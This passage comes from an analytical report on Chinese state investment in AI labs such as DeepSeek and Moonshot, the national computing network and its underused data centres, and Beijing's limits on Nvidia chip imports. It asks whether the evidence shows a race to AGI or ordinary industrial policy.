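| Software products before the first investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
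| Software products by 2023, adjusted for age and earlier output | 6.3 more | 14.4 more |
| Growth in software products, with the same adjustment | About 507 percentage points higher | About 380 percentage points higher |

Government funds thus chose companies with a weaker record, and those companies then grew faster. Their growth rate was higher partly because they started with fewer products. A firm that goes from one product to six has grown by 500 per cent, while a firm that goes from three to fifteen has grown by 400 per cent but added more than twice as many products. The study also can't show that government money caused the growth, since officials may have picked firms that were about to do well or given them contracts later. And a count of products doesn't measure their quality, so a frontier model would count the same as a program for reading number plates.

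Private investors still seem to have valued the government's judgement. Of the AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71 per cent received the government's first. When a fund run by the company's home city or province invested directly, the chance of later private investment was 21 percentage points higher than when an outside government fund invested through an intermediary. The effect was stronger for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors were responding more to the government's choice of company than to the money itself. A small government stake can therefore matter more than the amount invested suggests, although a company as well known as DeepSeek has little need for the publicity.

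The study gives little support to the idea that the state was racing to AGI before 2023. Government funds put 23 per cent of their money into AI firms, and private funds put in 21 per cent of theirs. If officials had believed unusually strongly in AI, the gap between them and investors who mainly wanted a profit should have been wider. The government money also went disproportionately to poorer provinces, which had few private investors. It was spread over 9,623 firms, at an average of about 19 million dollars each. This pattern fits industrial upgrading and regional development much better than a race to AGI.

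But the data end about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show whether China's leaders changed their minds afterwards. They also mostly reflect thousands of decisions by local officials who wanted companies in their own cities. The national AI fund is newer and answers to central ministries, so its stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot are more likely to reflect the central government's views.

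## State stakes in the leading AI labs

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap and capable models surprised Silicon Valley in early 2025, built them without state equity. The Information reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund, funded the lab entirely from his personal wealth until mid-2026. DeepSeek then needed far more money, partly because it was alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The state bought its first shares in the lab only when Liang decided to sell some.

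### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, and Liang himself supplied two-fifths of it:

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | 39% |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 20% |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 billion | 10% |
| JD.com, NetEase, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 billion each | 6% each |
| National AI fund | 980 million | 2% |

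Most of these sums appear in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026). The more exact figure for the national AI fund comes from 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Excluding Liang's own contribution, the fund's share of the money rises to about 3 per cent.

The 980 million yuan bought less than 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites a regulatory filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek. The filing valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan after the round, which puts the fund's stake at about 0.28 per cent. A source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gave a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, which would make the stake about 0.25 per cent.

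The fund did get better terms than any other investor. The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and hold their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. According to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), citing The Information, only the national AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and no lock-up. Reuters could not confirm this, but later Chinese coverage gives the same account of the fund's voting rights.

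Those votes can't decide anything, because Liang controlled 81.6 per cent of DeepSeek that August, according to WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces the ownership of Chinese companies. Direct ownership is probably more useful for the information it brings, since Chinese law lets direct shareholders of a limited company read its financial reports and the minutes of shareholder meetings.

The state may also have wanted a larger stake. Jiang mentions earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round. If that was the plan, the state's 2 per cent stake was limited more by how much Liang would sell to it than by how much it would pay.

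### The October round

DeepSeek started raising money again within weeks. In July, what appeared to be a transcript of Liang's meeting with his first investors spread online. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by the posts about his remarks.

By the time the funding round closed, DeepSeek had doubled its target from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan. 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026) attributes the increase to rising server prices and DeepSeek's desire for reserves in case the AI boom collapsed. During four months of talks, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries.

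The final total was 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly 16 billion dollars, and state investors supplied about 27 per cent of it. 智东西 gives only a range of 2 to 8 billion yuan for most of them, but the business registry allows a closer estimate. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists the 31 outside partners in the new partnership and their percentages. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 per cent, which implies that the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion. Multiplying that total by each state investor's percentage gives these sums:

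| State investor | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 8 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 8 billion |
| China Life, an insurer | 5 billion |
| China Telecom | 3 billion |
| CICC, an investment bank | 2 billion |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.7 billion |
| National AI fund (reported separately) | 1 billion |
| **Total** | **28.7 billion, or 27% of the round** |

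The registry doesn't list the national AI fund as a partner. But the partnership's 104.5 billion yuan is about 1 billion less than the full round, and that difference matches the fund's reported investment. The fund therefore probably bought its shares directly again and kept its voting rights.

The state's share of the money rose from 2 to 27 per cent in four months, while the national AI fund's share fell from about 2 to about 1 per cent. Almost all the growth came from institutions with commercial reasons to invest. The two telecom companies sell cloud services and could sell DeepSeek's models along with them. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai, which could take place in 2027 according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). China Life has to earn a return on its policyholders' money.

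DeepSeek was also selective about its investors. 杨 reports that it vetted the investors behind the participating funds, rejected at least one backer that several fund managers wanted to bring in, and refused nearly every request to change the terms. Investors received few documents about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a partnership.

The state investors in these two rounds own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek at the October valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Only the national AI fund's stake, about 0.4 per cent, seems to carry voting rights.

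### Moonshot, Kling, Zhipu and MiniMax

The national AI fund also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot at 35 billion dollars, though the amount it paid isn't public. WireScreen traced a combined 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, from the national pension fund with 7.4 per cent to a district office with 0.1 per cent. They invested through funds and partnerships, so none of them is on the company's share register.

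A pension fund that puts money into a private investment fund may have had no say in whether that fund invested in Moonshot. The 18.1 per cent is therefore a better measure of the state's financial interest in Moonshot than of any official's opinion of the company. It also suggests that 5 per cent is too low for DeepSeek, since some of the private funds in its two rounds may have government investors.

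According to 财新网, the national AI fund paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of Kling, the video generator owned by the social media company Kuaishou. That implies a valuation of about 123 billion yuan. The fund spent more on Kling than in either DeepSeek round, although Kling's main customers want advertisements and short films. The fund could expect a profit without believing, as some researchers do, that video models will help AI to understand the physical world.

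Cities have been more prominent as investors in Zhipu, one of China's first large-model start-ups. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in it. These cities compete for technology companies, so the timing probably reflects local rivalry more than a national plan for AGI.

Zhipu and MiniMax, another model developer, have since listed in Hong Kong and can now raise money from the public. In June 2026 Zhipu's market value was 95 billion dollars and MiniMax's was 17.7 billion. Alibaba, a private company, is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 per cent.

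| Lab | Known state money or share | Private money or share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | About 1 billion yuan (2% of the round) | About 50 billion, including 20 billion from Liang |
| DeepSeek, October 2026 | About 28.7 billion (27%) | About 77 billion |
| Moonshot | 18.1% of its Beijing company, all indirect | About 82% |
| Kling | 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14% | Mostly its parent, Kuaishou |
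| Zhipu | Several city investors; total share unclear | Public shareholders and technology companies |
| MiniMax | Total share unclear | Alibaba 12.6%; the founder keeps control through extra votes |

Private technology companies have done more than the state to finance these labs. WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five of the start-ups it calls "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Tencent and Alibaba also build their own frontier models, which they pay for mainly out of revenue. Their example, and that of DeepSeek before June 2026, shows that a Chinese company could reach the frontier without a state fund.

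### Vouchers, cheap power and government customers

Local governments also help AI companies without buying shares, for example by giving them computing vouchers. A voucher can help a small firm rent a few chips for a month, but it makes little difference to a frontier lab. Even a voucher for 10 million yuan would cover only about half the price of one B300 server, while DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised enough to buy more than 8,000 of these servers.

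Cheap electricity would save DeepSeek little compared with the price of its servers. The company is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to earlier reports cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts. At an illustrative price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running it for a year would cost about 61,000 yuan, excluding cooling. If the local government halved the electricity price, DeepSeek would save about 31,000 yuan a year on a machine that costs 19 million yuan. The server's price rose by 4 million yuan during the October fundraising, which is more than DeepSeek would save on its electricity in 100 years.

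The power discount is worth more to users of Chinese chips, which generally need more electricity for the same work. DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Even so, vouchers and power discounts mostly make computing cheaper for many ordinary users, which is what a government interested in industrial upgrading would want.

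The state can also support a lab by using its products. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes how many businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek's R1 model to their internal systems in 2025. Their adoption of R1 made DeepSeek better known but may have earned it little, because anyone can run its published models without paying for them.

### Whether Liang's investors share his forecast

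Liang has been open with investors about wanting AGI. According to Jiang's source, Liang brought it up repeatedly in an online meeting with them in May 2026 and said that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Fan and Li report that he also promised to keep releasing open-source models.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the leaked transcript, which The Low Down published in translation as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. In it, Liang says he expects AGI to arrive gradually. He thinks progress could speed up as AI helps with AI research, so he wants each DeepSeek model to be useful first of all in building the next one. He thinks the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, and says nobody has yet found a method that works.

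State investors almost certainly knew about this. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a July report by Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, on the transcript. State institutions put in most of their money three months later, so they were at least willing to support a company whose founder puts AGI ahead of profit.

But the same is true of many investors who probably have no view on AGI. Besides the luggage maker, 杨 names the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the gold and copper producer Zijin Mining among the companies that invested through Monolith's fund. Most of the industrial investors hoped to work with DeepSeek, the financial investors considered the likely return, and many also wanted to support Chinese models.

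Liang gave investors a reason to invest that doesn't depend on AGI. According to the transcript, he said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could still support itself as a listed company by selling access to its models. Judging by the price the October investors paid, the national AI fund's June stake has already gained about 46 per cent in four months without AGI.

According to the transcript, Liang also told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" when explaining why DeepSeek has to earn money. This is compatible with the national AI fund's investment a few weeks later, because the fund was buying shares and expected something in return.

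### What the small stakes mean

The national AI fund could be betting on AGI, buying influence and information, or promoting successful Chinese companies as the state does in other industries.

The fund's stakes look too small for a bet on AGI. It put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek when it had tens of billions left to invest. But DeepSeek had more willing investors than it could accept, so another billion from the state would mostly have replaced a billion from someone else. Leaders who expected AGI might therefore have been content to let Tencent provide the money.

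How the state divides its money among the labs is more informative. Liang complains in the transcript that China wastes resources by having too many companies build foundation models, when the United States has perhaps three. A government in a hurry could press the labs to merge or share their chips. Instead, the national AI fund has bought stakes in two competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and cities have backed Zhipu. Supporting several labs could still be a sensible way to race toward AGI if nobody knew which would succeed, but it is also consistent with hedging or ordinary industrial policy.

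A wish for influence and information would explain the special terms in June. As a precedent, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021 and gained one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. However, no public report mentions a board seat for the national AI fund at DeepSeek, and the government can already regulate the company and demand information from it without owning shares.

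A more mundane possibility is that the fund needed special terms because its own rules prevented it from joining Liang's partnership, as happened with the state investor that stayed out in October. The state institutions that joined in October accepted non-voting shares, so their main aim can't have been to influence DeepSeek's decisions.

Ordinary promotion of successful companies explains more of the evidence, including the investment in Kling, the cities' interest in Zhipu and most of the state money in DeepSeek's October round. State investors also had a political reason to buy. Chen reports that on 8 July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to invest in "hard technology", and a stake in China's most famous AI lab was a fairly safe way to show they were doing so.

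This explanation works less well for the national AI fund, which was supposed to look for small, young companies and had little reason to help DeepSeek raise money. Someone in the central government probably thought the state should own part of the country's leading lab. That person might expect AGI or just want the state to share in DeepSeek's profits and prestige.

The fund had a chance to show more conviction in the October round, when DeepSeek sought an extra 50 billion yuan, largely because the chips it needed had become more expensive. But the fund invested about the same amount as in June. Liang may have refused to sell it more, but there is no public report that the fund asked to buy more.

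## The national computing network: what is planned, built and used

China had more than 500 AI data centres in operation when DeepSeek was raising money for servers that cost 19 million yuan each, but many of the centres had few customers. The state wants to join them into a national computing network, so that a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Gansu almost as easily as it buys electricity. The plans involve far more money than Big Fund III or the national AI fund. Unlike chip factories, data centres also provide some evidence of their intended use.

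### How the network works

The network grew out of the 2022 programme "eastern data, western computing". Eastern China has most of the customers, but the west has cheaper power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour and that the climate there provides natural cooling for nearly ten months a year. The government chose eight regions as national hubs, with ten clusters of data centres, and has since added three zones for coordinating computing with power supply.

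By the end of 2025, China had 145 trunk cables around the hubs. A signal now takes less than 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs or from any province to a hub, according to an NDRC spokesperson quoted in 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

Computing capacity is traded over the cables. The official design, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, has one national node plus regional and industry nodes. A data centre registers its chips with a node and receives an identifying code for them. Customers search the listings and buy capacity, and the node schedules the job and sends the data to the chosen site. Xinhua reports more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers on the national marketplace.

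人民日报 (2026), the Chinese edition of the *People's Daily*, explains that the network moves data and tasks. At a hospital in Jingzhou, a radiologist sends CT scans to an AI system and gets a first analysis back in under ten seconds. Before China Mobile's Hubei branch connected its data centres, the job sometimes went to a machine hundreds of kilometres away and the radiologist had to wait. A user like this needs a little computing for a few seconds, and it doesn't matter to them which data centre provides it.

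China has moved other resources across the country in the same way. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes a 50-year, estimated $62 billion project to carry water from south to north, and power lines that carry electricity from west to east. The government made eastern provinces take the western electricity whether or not it was the cheapest. Planners who had already moved water and power this way could have proposed a computing network without any view on AGI.

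The programme also started modestly. Direct investment had reached about 43.5 billion yuan by mid-2024, or somewhat under 20 billion a year.

### The plans of 2026

On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, with Xi Jinping presiding, called for faster construction of six kinds of infrastructure, including computing. In the official summary, Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026), this call comes directly after a passage on domestic demand, and AI comes up only later. The decision most clearly shows that the leaders wanted more construction to support a weak economy.

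In June, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips. The state would link the scattered sites by 2028. Government bonds and state investment funds would pay for most of the plan, with some money from banks and private investors. Bloomberg's sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

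Parts of the draft were not new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they published guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. The deadline is also older, since the government's 2025 action plan for linking computing power, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aimed to connect most public computing by 2028. Treating the June report as a fresh sign of urgency would therefore count some old evidence twice. The bond funding would be more informative if it survives into the final plan, because the central government could have borrowed the same money for something else.

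On 31 July, the NDRC cited a figure of 4 trillion yuan for new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030. Its spokesperson attributed the number to "relevant institutions", so it is an outside forecast and not a budget (刘, 2026, *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). The NDRC itself promised to guide planning and help investors get the resources they need (每日经济新闻, 2026, *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*).

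The government hasn't explained how the 2 trillion and 4 trillion figures are related. The simplest reading is that the smaller sum is part of the larger one. Bloomberg's 2 trillion figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC expects investment to come mainly from enterprises, including private ones. If so, state-led projects would account for about half of the 4 trillion, and adding the two figures to get 6 trillion would count that half twice.

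The private companies' budgets make this reading harder to accept. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) puts planned investment for 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, about 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance. At that rate the three would invest 3.4 trillion in five years, leaving only 0.6 trillion of the forecast total for everyone else. Some of their money goes abroad or to things other than data centres, and the forecasters may have counted only facilities that will join the network. The two sums could also cover different things.

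The June draft alone comes to 400 billion yuan a year, more than 20 times the early rate. That is about 70 per cent of the 560 billion yuan China would spend each year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and much closer to that level than the research grants or Big Fund III. If the state spends this much, AI computing will be one of its major commitments. But Bloomberg links the plan to wider use of AI in healthcare, transport and city management, as the industrial upgrading hypothesis predicts.

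### What the capacity figure measures

By June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing, 177 per cent more than a year earlier. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT wants 9,800 EFLOPS and 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030. The investment target covers communications networks as well as computing, so analysts shouldn't add it to the other investment figures.

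The 2,185 EFLOPS figure adds up the theoretical speeds of chips across the country. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, has published national totals for years. One early edition, the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, put all computing in mainland China at 135 EFLOPS. These totals help track how much equipment the country has, but no one can use all of it as a single machine.

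Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 calculations and that a lab gets 35 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. The lab would finish in a day and a half if it could use all 2,185 EFLOPS, and in about six months if it used 60,000 chips that each do 300 trillion calculations a second. The shorter time isn't achievable in practice, because the chips that make up the 2,185 EFLOPS belong to many owners, sit in hundreds of buildings and often can't run the same software.

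The total can change even more with precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 or 32 bits, while AI training mostly uses 16 or 8, and inference sometimes only 4. A chip does more calculations a second with fewer bits. Nvidia's A100, for example, does 19.5 trillion a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion with 16 bits, so a total could differ 16-fold depending on which speed the statisticians used.

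China's official series seems to contain a jump of this kind. The chip-industry news site Laoyaoba reported an official figure of 90 EFLOPS of AI computing for the end of 2024. The NDRC later reported 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 and said this was 2.5 times the level a year earlier, which implies about 750 in March 2025. Capacity can't have grown eightfold in three months. The market research firm IDC's estimates imply about 725 EFLOPS for 2024, so officials probably moved to a method like IDC's. Counting at lower precision would explain most of the jump, though a wider survey of data centres may also have contributed.

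The annual growth of 177 per cent starts after that jump, so it is probably real. The official target for the rest of the decade requires much slower growth, about 40 per cent a year, to get from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS. MIIT may have chosen a target it expects to beat, but a government that expected AGI before 2030 would have had good reason to set a higher one.

### Idle centres and scarce chips

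Local governments rushed into AI data centre projects after ChatGPT's release. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders for such projects in 2024, including plans in small places such as Dong'e, a county in Shandong that wanted a centre worth 1.5 billion yuan.

By 2025 the country had built many centres without enough users. CAICT found 3.8 billion card-hours of supply that year, where a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, and 1.4 billion of use, or 36.8 per cent. That supply equals about 430,000 chips available all year. The official capacity figure for mid-2025 implies about 2.5 million chips as fast as an A100, so CAICT's count probably covers only part of the country.

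Other estimates are lower. 心智观察所's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) cites Reuters sources who put some data centres' use at 20 to 30 per cent. It also describes a centre for about a thousand chips in a western city, with less than half its racks filled. Its servers were less than 30 per cent busy, and it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. A JPMorgan report repeated an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. 心智观察所 objects that this figure mixes AI centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company records.

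"Utilisation" also has several meanings. It can refer to how many racks hold equipment, how often the machines are on, how heavily the chips are used, how much useful training they complete, or how much of the capacity brings in money. A centre might fill half its racks, rent out those servers 60 per cent of the time, and have customers who keep the chips 50 per cent busy. It could accurately report 50 per cent utilisation, or 15 per cent if it multiplied the three figures.

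The causes were partly political. 赛格大道 explains that local governments measure success by money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, which officials can put in a report. The companies that rent the chips care about reliability and the cost of each answer. Many centres were also poorly matched to demand, because planners in 2023 and 2024 had prepared for large training jobs, while most businesses turned out to want existing models to adapt or use as they were. Chinese chips added to the difficulty, because moving software to them from Nvidia's takes a lot of engineering work.

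In 2026 China still had idle computing capacity, even though good chips were scarce. The research arm of the server maker Inspur estimated average use at about 30 per cent, yet local governments and companies were building or planning nearly 400 more centres. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that hardly a single chip in the company's cloud servers was idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames the underused capacity on incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers.

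Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, describes three mismatches in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. First, capacity built for large training jobs may not suit the smaller jobs used for inference. Second, demand peaks at certain hours and leaves machines idle at others. Third, places with cheap power lack customers, and power is short where the customers are.

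Even paying customers leave much of their chips' capacity unused. Fang Lei, who chairs the computing company DataCanvas, said in China Securities Journal's *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026) that most customers other than foundation-model developers struggle to use more than 20 per cent of their chips' capacity on a single task. Fang compared this to hiring a car for a month and driving it for two or three days.

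A shared network could help with this part of the problem. A manager at a large computing centre in Zhengzhou told Xinhua (*“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, 2026) that scheduling jobs across sites had raised use from under 50 per cent to full load. This is the operator's own account, but the method is plausible, because jobs that can wait until night can run on machines that would otherwise be idle.

The idle data centres are weak evidence of what Beijing expects from AI. They could be the result of a rush to AGI, but Chinese cities overbuild in many industries. Yicai's urban research institute found that 257 cities mentioned drones and other low-altitude aircraft in their new five-year plans, while 212 mentioned new materials and 119 mentioned AI. Towns and counties also compete, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen 2026) reports that some have beaten major cities to new data centres.

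Policymakers now put more weight on getting people to use the capacity. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told China Daily about plans for "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to serve small firms. According to 廉 (2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers. A government preparing for a race to AGI would more likely have given the spare capacity to its best labs, if the chips were good enough for those labs.

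### The largest clusters

The chips that train a frontier model have to be similar and need very fast connections between them. Engineers call such a group a cluster, but it is much smaller than the ten national "clusters", which are whole districts of data centres. The largest sites and fleets with published chip numbers include these:

| Site or fleet | Size | Owner or operator | Status and use |
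|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou, core node of the national supercomputing internet | 60,000 Chinese AI chips | Run by a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon | Working on jobs from Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere |
| Zhihui Lantu centre, Qingyang | Designed for 100,000 chips; 108 EFLOPS | Owner unclear | Under construction |
| Jinan city network | Planned to the standard of a 100,000-chip cluster | A city investment company | Planned |
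| Alibaba Cloud | More than 100,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips | Alibaba | Working for cloud customers, possibly at several sites |

If each Zhengzhou chip does 300 trillion calculations a second, the site has a capacity of 18 EFLOPS, less than 1 per cent of the national total. The operator sells this capacity to many users, whereas the American companies that have 100,000-chip clusters use those clusters for their own models.

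The Qingyang figures call for some caution. A total of 108 EFLOPS from 100,000 chips is more than 1,000 trillion calculations a second per chip, over three times the A100's 16-bit speed. The planners must be expecting much faster chips or counting at lower precision. The project's cost of 5.1 billion yuan is only 51,000 yuan per chip, which looks like a budget for buildings, power and cooling, with tenants bringing most of the chips. 赛格大道 reports that less than 20 per cent of the racks are filled in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips at another western park.

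Private labs seldom publish the size or location of their training clusters, so this list may leave out the most important ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses. State telecom companies own about a third of the national total. A state company may therefore own the building where a private lab trains its models, and spending on that building is evidence that the company expects rental income but not necessarily that it expects AGI.

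Although China has hundreds of half-empty AI centres, its leading developers also pay to train models in other countries. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in South-East Asia and elsewhere, which American export rules still allowed in September 2026, according to 赛格大道. ByteDance has invested more than 2.1 billion dollars in the Malaysian state of Johor. The labs go abroad partly because the first and largest stage of training needs very stable chips, and Chinese chips are still catching up.

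### Whether scattered sites could train one model

To train a frontier model on all its scattered sites together, the state would have to send large amounts of data between them. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates a correction to each of the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections before the next step. A model the size of DeepSeek's earlier one, with 671 billion parameters, produces about 1.3 trillion bytes of corrections at 16-bit precision. A long-distance link that carries 400 billion bits a second would need 27 seconds to send them. Over 200,000 steps, the waiting would add about two months.

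The 20-millisecond delay between hubs adds little more than an hour over the same 200,000 steps, so the capacity of the cables matters far more. Engineers can work around limited capacity. Using ten links instead of one would cut the two months to about six days. Each site can also train its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before combining results, which reduces the traffic a hundredfold but may make the model slightly worse. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres.

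Google did this with a few large sites, identical chips and a single owner, whereas China's idle capacity is in hundreds of small centres with different chips and software. It looks feasible to join three or four of the best sites, but not 500. 心智观察所 notes that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less useful work than a well-tuned one of 200. The trading platform doesn't solve this problem, because its basic function is to find a suitable site for each task. In June 2026 the NDRC itself said that the technology for monitoring and scheduling computing still needed breakthroughs.

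Spreading computing across many sites is nonetheless weaker evidence against an AGI race than it was in 2023. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good answers. Generating those attempts is inference, so scattered sites can do much of it. A leader who expected AGI would also want plenty of inference capacity, because an AI system that can do most people's jobs is of little use if the country can run only a few copies.

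The government is planning bigger sites too. MIIT's new five-year plan calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000 chips and with 100,000 or more, according to Shanghai Securities News (2026). China Mobile is building parks that will draw a gigawatt or more and has contracts for over 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. In Ulanqab, where DeepSeek is building, existing and planned data centres total about 12.5 gigawatts, more than half the capacity Everlyn and colleagues count in the whole country today. Most of the Ulanqab capacity hasn't been built yet, and many companies will share it.

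One gigawatt could supply roughly 500,000 chips, including cooling, based on the power use of a B300 server. A single park of that size would be large enough for frontier training, so the argument from dispersal will be much weaker if these parks fill up. Chinese builders can build them quickly, as they routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year.

They will find it harder to fill them with chips. 赛格大道 estimates that China's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Filling a one-gigawatt park would take almost a fifth of that output. If Beijing reserved that many chips for a single lab while Alibaba and the telecom companies went short, industrial upgrading would be a poor explanation for the decision. Neither MIIT's plan for large clusters nor the June draft, as reported, names a lab that would get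 the chips.

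## Limits on foreign chips: self-reliance at the price of compute

China is short of good AI chips, yet the government has kept most of Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance wanted to buy them with their own money, so letting them in would have cost the state very little. The government gave up computing power that China's best labs could have used within months, in the hope of having a stronger domestic chip industry later.

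### How the limits developed

Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, describes how China discouraged its big technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips during 2025, citing security concerns. Nvidia had 95 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2022 but said its share had fallen to zero by November 2025. American export controls caused much of that fall, but price also mattered. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, writes that Chinese companies avoided the RTX 6000D, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, because it was too expensive for its performance. Since companies didn't much want the chip, China lost little compute by discouraging them from buying it.

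In autumn 2025 regulators told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel their orders, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. A private company with state funding had to suspend a site in the north-west where it had planned to use Nvidia chips. Most Chinese data centres have had some state support, so the rule could affect most of the industry. Free Malaysia Today's sources didn't identify the agency behind the order and weren't sure that the rule was nationwide. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the rule as in force.

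The H200 was much harder to refuse. It was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The United States later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in May 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. American paperwork may have caused some of the delay, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*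 reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing partly relented that month. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. That was less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the exemptions as temporary help for labs training frontier models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

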